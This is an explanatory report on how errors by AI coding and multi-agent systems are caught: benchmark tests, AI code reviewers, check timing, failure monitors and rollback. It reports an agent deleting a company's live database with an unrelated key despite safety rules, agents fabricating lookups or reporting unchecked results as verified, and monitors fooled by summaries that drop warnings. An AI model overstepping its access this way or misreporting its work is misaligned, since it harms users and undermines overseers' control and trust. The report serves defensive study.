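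The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers still would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, agents scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests.

Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark's tests don't check. A rejection doesn't prove a serious fault, because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches while rating the average human patch 90% of the way to being ready.

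METR's experiment was harder on the agents than ordinary work would be, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas the human patches had already been through review. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally require tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write patches that maintainers like better.

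### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Some patches that pass a benchmark's tests are wrong. The SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, based on the official fixes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the results for 39 agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests.

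But a test can also reject code that does what the task asked. Suppose a test of the shop's refund program expects the message "Refund window closed". A program that correctly refuses a late refund but says "Too late for a refund" will fail. According to OpenAI, tests from pull requests are prone to this because developers wrote them to confirm one change, not to define every acceptable solution. SWE-ABS found and repaired such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks.

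Shen and colleagues checked these verdicts by re-examining 90 patches, 60 of which had failed the stronger tests. They reclassified eight of the 60 as correct. In seven of those, the test required a detail that the task did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. They also reclassified as incorrect three of the 30 patches that had passed every test, after finding inputs that the official fix handled and the patch did not.

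On SWE-bench Verified, weak tests look like a larger problem than tests that reject valid work. Epoch AI estimates that between 5% and 10% of its tasks are flawed in some way. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the original tests, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. With a sample of 27 tasks, the true rate could be several times higher, but it would have to be much higher to match the 18.6%.

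### AI reviewers on wrong patches

Many developers now have a second model review each change. Shen and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether such a review can catch what the tests missed. Three Claude models each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. All 90 patches had passed the original tests, but by the corrected labels 55 were wrong and 35 were right. Each reviewer received the task description and the whole repository, and could run commands and write its own tests. It had no access to the official fix, the benchmark's tests or the internet.

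| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught at low effort | Wrong patches caught at high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% | 0.5 cents |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected the patch in 205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (a recall of 41%) and in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches (a false-positive rate of 9%).

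Suppose a team receives 1,000 patches that pass its tests, of which 167 are wrong. That is the share among Django patches, the kind used in this experiment. At these average rates, a reviewer would reject about 69 of the wrong patches and 71 of the correct ones. The reviewer would accept the other 860, of which about 98 would be wrong. The review would cut the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 11.4%, and about half of its rejections would be mistakes.

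The real recall may be higher than 41%. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably accept them. When those patches are excluded, the experiment no longer shows that more effort helps.

### AI reviewers on other defects

Recall was higher in a test on security flaws. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Agents built on eight models reviewed each change as it had looked when the project merged it. They found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and those built on Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 sol found the most. Whatever checks the projects had at the time had missed all of these flaws, since every change was merged.

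To get credit, an agent had to explain the cause of the flaw, and another model judged whether it had. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who follows such a report might fix something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place. In one case, part of a program had switched to a new way of numbering its tables, but a caller outside the changed lines still used the old numbers. A general warning about that call earned no credit because it didn't identify the mismatch.

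The eight models tended to miss the same flaws. Twenty-three flaws, about 9% of the total, got past all eight. If the models had missed flaws independently, only about 4% (0.675⁸), or about 11 flaws, would have got past all eight, even if each model had missed 67.5% of the flaws, as the one with the lowest recall did.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into automatic tests. A coding agent then revised each change to follow an AI reviewer's comments, and the tests checked whether the revision resolved the issues the human had raised. The AI reviewers, which included Claude Code and Codex, covered about 40% of those issues. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agent found only about a third of the known defects.

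False alarms depend heavily on how a reviewer works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often said correct code failed its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. The 9% false-alarm rate in Shen and colleagues' experiment may be low because their reviewers could run the code and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. Yang and colleagues also had the agents review the changes after the flaws were fixed, and the agents often repeated almost the same warning.

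In the developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said that the comments were too long or complex at least half the time.

### What tests and reviewers each miss

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, all 55 wrong patches passed the original tests, and the AI reviewers caught some of them by reading and running the code. The stronger tests had caught nearly all 55, including many that the reviewers accepted. But three wrong patches passed even the stronger tests, and only a close comparison with the official fix revealed them.

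Maintainers also catch problems that tests aren't designed to find, such as code that works but duplicates something the project already has. Tests can catch problems that reviewers miss by trusting the author's account of the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, that contained a faulty condition. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Every AI reviewer approved the change, but a test of the intended behaviour would have failed.

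The reviewers in that study ran code in only about 8% of their turns and spent the rest reading and searching. In another case, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Since reviewers may seldom run code even when they can, a harness could require them to run at least one test of the changed behaviour before approving anything.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own reviewers

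OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI reviewers and use them on their own code. They have data from far more real changes than any benchmark covers, but they choose which figures to publish, and nobody knows how many defects those changes contained.

OpenAI deliberately accepts lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as

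P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes a developer ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five minutes in lost concentration. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would waste a full working day, a 3% chance is enough. A comment that saves five minutes by catching a typo isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right. A single threshold for all comments will therefore be too strict for dangerous bugs or too loose for trivial ones.

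OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. These rates are an imperfect measure of the reviewer's accuracy, since authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less time to think, its recall dropped faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, so they might miss some of the same errors, but the researchers also suggest that the two kinds of code may differ.

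Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive approach, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check one another's findings. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings is probably higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system.

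Anthropic's tool flags an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50 lines. This works out to at most 7.5 issues per thousand lines for the large changes and at least 10 for the small ones. The rate may be lower for large changes because they contain more repetitive code, or because AI reviewers, like people, find fewer issues per line when they have more to read.

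A review costs $15 to $25 on average, roughly 200 times what Claude Opus 5.5 cost per review in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the experiment used a single reviewer and its Django patches were probably much smaller than many of the changes companies review.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the closest thing to a recall figure from either company. Anthropic re-examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. All of those bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average.

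Augment Code tested seven review tools, including its own, which came first. Its reported results illustrate the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. Codex found only 29% of the issues, but 68% of its comments were valid. Claude Code found 51% of the issues, but only 23% of its comments were valid, so a developer would have to read about four comments for each valid one.

### Whether review can keep pace

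The amount of code to review has grown quickly. According to research that Shen and colleagues cite, 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor agent added 281% more lines of code in the first month, though the increase faded after two months. On another project, one developer used an agent to match three years of their earlier pull requests in three days. In teams that used AI heavily, review time per pull request rose 91%.

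Some agents' pull requests get more review than others'. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found records of human or automatic review for 51% of the pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only 5% of those by Codex. Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while Codex's typically got one or two quick ones. Claude Code's had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours. The study has no such records for code written by people, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the change.

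At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to review all that code. Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review in 2016. At the same reading speed, eight times as much code would take them almost 26 hours. Reviewers who don't have the time will skim, and they may also become less careful as they approve one change after another, as people do with permission prompts.

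*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can fully replace human reviewers. Part of its evidence is that agents went from solving about 1.7% of SWE-bench tasks to more than 70% by late 2025. But those scores come from the benchmark's tests, and METR's maintainers rejected many of the patches that passed. An agent that writes good patches also may not be good at judging them. Anthropic's tool leaves it to a person to approve changes.

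As teams produce more code, reviewers need to catch a larger share of the faulty changes as well as work faster. Suppose a team used to produce 100 faulty changes a year and its reviewers caught half, so 50 reached users. If the team now writes eight times as many changes and the same share are faulty, reviewers would have to catch 94% of the 800 faulty changes to keep the number that reach users at 50. If agents made half as many mistakes per change, reviewers would still have to catch about 88%, well above the 78% that the best AI reviewer reached on security flaws.

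## Experiments on checking early or late in a run

To catch more of an agent's errors, a team can use a better check or run the same check at a better time. Several experiments from 2026 compare checks at different points in a run, but most of them also changed something besides the timing, usually what the checker could do about an error it found.

### A false figure passed along four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) makes the strongest case for early checks. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, a writer agent turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer cannot check the report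 against the filings.

In one of their examples, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an incorrect 8.3% rise, the writer invents an explanation by blaming supply chain problems, and the reviewer praises the reasoning as sound.

Singh and Pawar measured how detection changes along the chain by planting 346 false figures in answers to 140 questions, straight after the researcher's step. They shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then judged whether the figures in each agent's output were plausible, without any reference data, while a simple program compared them with the correct values.

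| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program with reference data | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers did worse further along the chain, and the largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones. Part of the decline may be harmless, because the rates count all 346 figures at every stage and so treat a figure the writer left out as missed. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, about 39% of the planted figures never reached the final report.

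A better judge detects more errors, but not enough to replace reference data. Immediately after the researcher's step, the detection rate ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. The models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be 15% higher without looking odd.

### Timing and the power to correct

Singh and Pawar then ran the chain three ways: with no check, with the program checking only the final report, and with the program checking at every handoff between agents.

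| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the two kinds of check also differed in what they could do. At a handoff, the program marked the wrong figure and told the next agent to use the right one. At the end, it could only record what it had found, because no agent remained to correct the report.

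The end check left the reports unchanged, so it could not have removed any figures, and the 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is probably due to chance. The same applies to the consistency score, which was 0.28 points higher with the end check. The handoff checks therefore probably lowered quality by less than the 0.51 points that Singh and Pawar report. Their scoring model had no access to the correct figures, so it could not score reports on accuracy.

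In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the wrong figures in the reviewer's output. If someone had corrected all of those after an end check, at most 32.9% would have survived, which is much lower than 58.4% but still twice the rate with handoff checks. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models. Correcting a finished report also takes more work, since someone has to recalculate the percentages and rewrite the explanations based on the wrong figure.

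Much of the difference between 58.4% and 16.2% therefore probably comes from the ability to correct errors. The fairest evidence on timing is that the same program's detection rate fell from 91.9% after the first agent to 67.1% after the last.

The handoff checks often produced incomplete repairs. In 87 of the 266 cases where they caught a false figure, the next agent removed it without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Only one of the 266 interventions was mistaken, but the program could compare figures with the correct values, which few real checkers can do.

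### Multiplying the escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for how many false figures will get past a series of checks. The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. The chances of escape were therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and the formula multiplies them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

This predicts that 10.6% of the figures survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which can prevent the program from recognizing a figure.

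More basically, multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on just the figures that got past the earlier checks. The first check caught 261 of the 346 figures, and the other two added only 5 of the remaining 85, bringing the total to 76.9%. If the second check had caught 51.7% of the figures the first one missed, those two alone would have caught 88%. The first check had already caught most of the figures the other two flagged. All three ran the same program with the same reference data, so it isn't surprising that they missed the same figures.

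Multiplying the share of figures that the three checks missed (23.1%) by the share that remain at the end without any checks (60.7%) gives 14.0%, which is closer to the measured result. The remaining two percentage points could be figures that a check caught but the next agent kept.

Singh and Pawar use their formula to advise putting the first check at the first handoff and skipping the last one if resources are short. Their experiment was almost bound to favour this advice, because they planted every error before the first handoff and the third check received text that the first two had already helped to correct. The third check's 10.7% therefore doesn't show how well a single check at that point would do. The same kind of program found 65.0% of the figures in the writer's output when no earlier check had intervened.

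Errors can also start later, as many did in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. If the writer invents a figure, a check on the researcher's output cannot catch it.

### Warnings lost in a summary

A chain of agents can also lose the information that a claim is unverified. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tests this with requests that carry a note that their authorisation is unconfirmed. One model summarises the note, a second compresses it for storage, and a monitor then decides whether to approve the request.

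When the monitors received the original note, they approved almost none of the 40 risky requests. After the summary and compression, the note often included only the claim that someone had authorised the request, and the monitors approved many more risky requests. A larger summarising model usually kept the warning but moved it to the end of the text, and the monitors still approved many risky requests. However, monitors that received the original note also rejected many of the 16 safe requests, and the one built on Qwen2.5-14B rejected all of them.

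### Where 95 failed runs could have been caught

Singh and Pawar chose where to insert errors, whereas Wang and colleagues at Villanova University traced errors that arose naturally in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

| What the agents were doing when the fault entered | Runs |
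|---|---|
| Setting up the task | 13 |
| Planning or delegating | 24 |
| Carrying out a step | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Verifying work or deciding whether it was complete | 9 |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 |
| Delivering the result | 1 |

Forty of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 25 were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place, and 10 were misread or overlooked observations. In 10 runs, a manager agent garbled the task or gave its team a different one. A later check that compared the team's answer with the task the team received could have approved a wrong answer, because the task itself was wrong.

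In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. In 60 of those (88%), an agent received the evidence and did not act on it. In 41 runs the agents never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it makes agents look worse at recovery than they are. A run in which a response removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out.

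Claude also judged which controls would have reached each failure, meaning that the control could have observed the error and acted on whatever the error affected. More than one control could reach the same failure. The last column below is inferred from the study's definitions.

| Control | Failures it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
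| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 | During or after the run |
| Task contract | 67% | 17 | From the start |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 | Before an action |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 | During the run |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% | 20 | When the agent stores the fact |
| Human review | 33% | 0 | At any point |
| Tests | 21% | 8 | Once there is something to test |

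Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the percentages show how often each control had a chance to catch an error, not how often it would have caught one. A judge could have read the right evidence in 74% of the failures, but it might still have overlooked that evidence, as AI judges often do. The study also has no successful runs, so it can't measure how many false alarms each control would raise. Tests probably did poorly partly because most of the tasks were questions, which rarely come with a test to run.

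No human checked Claude's annotations either. People had previously marked a decisive error in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those, Claude's starting point was within one step of that error. The two labels have different definitions, so they would not always match even if both were correct. Claude also had the information that every run had failed, which may make evidence look more obvious than it would to a judge in the middle of a run.

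In 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system. The study therefore can't show how well any control would stop a payment or a deletion.

One failure they found began outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the lead agent. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Screening the agents' plans and actions would not catch this, but a check at the end could, if it traced the answer back to the step that produced it.

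### Alarms before the end of a run

A monitor that reads the log during a run might raise an alarm in time if the log often contains evidence of the error. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave it 2,659 partial logs from 300 failed and 300 successful command-line runs and asked it whether each run had already passed lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered.

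The monitor recognised 18.2% of the cases past lock-in when given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when given the task's core requirements. About 82% of its alarms were correct, and it flagged only 2% to 3% of the early logs from successful runs. But it gave almost no advance warning. It flagged 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero.

The requirements helped much more with some errors than with others.

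| Type of error | Recall with the task's name | Recall with its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |

A monitor can detect a blocked command from the log whatever the task is, but it can detect a missing feature only if it has information, such as a task contract, showing that the user asked for it.

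The lack of advance warning is partly because Zhao and colleagues asked the monitor whether a run had *already* passed lock-in, so it should not have raised an alarm before that point. The monitor also could not run commands to test an agent's assumptions about the machine, and it had no special training for the job. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from past runs and their outcomes to estimate the risk of failure while a run is still going.

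During training, a monitor can learn which tasks are hard instead of which runs are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other only once. A monitor could give every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk without reading any of the runs.

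Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Here there are 10 failed and 10 successful runs, which make 100 pairs. The monitor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties between attempts at the same task. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, even though its scores don't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

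When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.55. In one set of runs by Llama 3 agents, the score rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty. In another set, by a stronger coding model, it stayed at chance throughout. In their simulations, stopping unpromising runs early helped an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget only once the score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

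That threshold applies to saving computing time. A shop might accept a much less accurate monitor if an alarm only paused a payment until someone checked it. Stopping or redirecting a run is riskier, because many agents recover from errors on their own. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor that predicted failure well still lowered the success rate, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

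### Waiting for an answer

On some tasks it may be better to let the agent finish before checking its work. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents answered difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches, and stated their confidence after every step. Confidence at the end predicted failure fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal tested scored above 0.60. These figures pool different questions, so some of the 0.85 may come from recognising hard questions.

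Of the agents that reported confidence below 80% halfway through a run, 68% went on to fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. At the end of a run, 95% of the answers given with confidence below 80% were wrong, but these made up only 46% of the failures.

How the agents search may explain the difference. On one set of web questions, they abandoned a line of search 8.5 times per run on average. An agent's confidence in a lead that it later drops is weak evidence about its final answer.

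Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One paused the agent in the middle of a run and made it reflect and replan. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was low, restarted the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models and on all three benchmarks.

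In Singh and Pawar's experiment, only the early checks could lead to a correction. In this one, the late check had the stronger remedy because it gave the agent a fresh start, whereas the early check left the agent with everything it had already read. So neither experiment isolates the effect of timing.

Restarting was also safe because searching the web changes nothing. On command-line tasks, where actions alter files, confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because their earlier actions limited what they could do next.

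### Choosing which agent to repair

In a team of agents, the best place to intervene also depends on which agents an error reaches. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted false facts in six kinds of agent team built on Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in material that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached a single agent. Screening shared material can therefore prevent much more damage than screening one agent's input.

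Once a team's answers have become worse, a developer has to find the agent responsible. The agent whose work has deteriorated most may only be passing on someone else's error. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, subtracts the part of each agent's decline that its inputs explain:

unexplained decline of agent v = Δhᵥ − Σ wᵥᵤ Δhᵤ

Here Δhᵥ is the drop in the quality of agent v's work compared with a healthy run. The sum covers every agent u whose output v receives. The weight wᵥᵤ, estimated from earlier runs, is how strongly a decline in the quality of u's work affects v's. REPA treats a negative result as zero and picks the agent with the largest unexplained decline.

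Suppose a researcher agent's score drops by 0.6 and the score of the analyst that relies on it drops by 0.7. If the weight is 0.9, the researcher's drop explains 0.54 of the analyst's, leaving 0.16 unexplained. The researcher has no agent before it, so its whole 0.6 is unexplained, and REPA picks the researcher. A developer who looked for the largest drop would repair the analyst instead.

To test REPA, Yu and colleagues replaced some agents' instructions with an order to produce only a placeholder. REPA identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a rule that picks the agent with the largest change. In a separate test, accuracy was about 17% with the faults in place. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that REPA chose raised accuracy to about 31%, close to the 32% of a team without faults. Restoring the last agent, a random one or the one with the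 largest change helped less.

A placeholder is much easier to notice than a plausible false figure. The method also needs a healthy run on the same question for comparison. A developer who has just changed one agent's instructions might have such a run, but the shop would not have one for a new refund request.

Yu and colleagues also tested where to supply extra evidence in healthy teams. Giving retrieved passages to one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With all three models, this worked better than giving the passages to the agents at the start of the workflow, and it used fewer tokens. Giving them to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens, and accuracy was clearly higher with one model, slightly higher with another and lower with the third.

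## Undoing actions, and the cost of each kind of check

An agent that has paid a refund or deleted a file can't simply start the task again, as a web-search agent can. The value of a late check therefore depends on how much of the damage someone can still repair. An early check prevents the damage, but it costs money on every action, including the great majority that are correct.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

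Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting some storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and found a key that permitted the deletion in an unrelated file. The storage held the live database, and a single call erased it in nine seconds, along with the backups, which were kept too close to the database to survive.

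PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says that Railway did not ask for confirmation and that the project's settings included explicit safety rules for the agent. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings. Crane began to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which keeps its own disaster backups, later restored the data.

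Most of the details come from Crane, who was consulting lawyers at the time. The agent also wrote in an apology that it had guessed instead of verifying, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

The loss of the database was obvious without an output review. The company needed either a check before the call that deleted it or a backup that the agent's key couldn't reach, and luckily Railway had such a backup. But restoring the data didn't help the customers who had come to collect a car while the records were missing.

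### Reverse calls and saved versions

GoEx, which Patil and colleagues use to argue for checking results after execution, has two ways to undo an action. One is a *reverse call*, such as deleting a message the agent just posted. GoEx looks up the call in a table of known reversals. If the table doesn't have one, a language model writes it, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get a new kind of reversal wrong once. Developers who can't accept that error can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

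A reverse call can also do damage. If the call that deletes Slack messages takes the number of messages as an input, even the right call will delete too many if that number is too high. For databases and files, GoEx can first test the action and its reversal in an isolated container. Copying a whole database would be slow, so the model writes a miniature version for the test. If the model misinterprets the database, the same mistake may appear in the action, the reversal and the miniature.

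The other way to undo an action is *versioning*. A database can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back, and Git can restore earlier versions of files. This is more reliable because nobody has to work out the opposite of each action, but it takes more storage, and other users of the database may have to wait until the user decides.

For actions that can't be undone, GoEx relies on *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can reach. It releases only the credentials for services that the user's request mentions, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank account. The current version does this with a simple text match, which could fail if the Slack message were about the bank. At PocketOS, such a limit would have helped only if it had also kept the agent away from the stray key. GoEx is a design, and Patil and colleagues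 report no measurements of how often its reversals work.

### Snapshots and rewinds

A harness can also copy the agent's whole workspace before a risky command. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that treats each command as a transaction. It runs harmless commands directly, blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, and takes a snapshot before running any other command that changes files. If the command ends with an error code, the sandbox restores the snapshot; otherwise, it discards the snapshot.

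In Yan's tests, the sandbox rolled back all 20 failures. Yan reports that the sandbox added 14.5% to the running time, but by the published timings, installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Copying a 250-megabyte project took most of the extra time, so a larger project would take longer unless the system copied only what had changed.

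The larger weakness is that the sandbox rolls back only when it gets an error code. An edit that changes the wrong line and deletes a currency setting returns no error, so the sandbox would discard the snapshot that could have restored the setting. To recover from silent failures, a harness has to keep its snapshots until a later check has examined the result.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the files and the agent's context together at every step and keeps these copies for the whole run. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it picks an earlier step and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores both the files and the context to that step and adds the note. Zhuang and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on 82 engineering tasks, each with a series of related requirements.

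| Strategy after a failed submission | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a small model checking every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind to a chosen step | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why rewinding worked better than starting over. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. An agent that carried on from its mistakes overwrote the six files and never recreated them exactly. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs to the library each time, and failed on all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the step just before the catalogue, which kept the repairs and restored the files.

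An agent's files and context have to be rewound together. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound only the context, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that never rewound, presumably because the context no longer matched the files.

After each failed submission in this test of AgentRewind, the benchmark identified the first requirement the agent had missed, and few real tasks provide such feedback. The results therefore show how much undoing helps once an error has been noticed. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where rewinding solved 83.1% of 89 tasks and carrying on solved 78.7%, a difference of four tasks.

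*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which either the agent or a reviewing model can decide to roll back. The reviewing model inspects the run at intervals, more often when the run looks troubled. If it decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest saved step at which the obstacle is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible. The notes kept after the rollback leave out claims about the current state. For example, a note that a library is installed becomes false when the system returns to a step before the installation. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

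Research on recovery is still fairly rare. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found much more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovery.

### Classifying actions by reversibility

Classifying actions in advance by whether a harness can undo them lets it reserve its strictest checks for those it can't. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes and applies them to 536 tools that agents can call.

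| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
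| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class. These labels are drafts and may understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI assistant's suggestions, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a harder-to-undo class and six moved to an easier one. The counts describe which tools are available, not how often agents call them.

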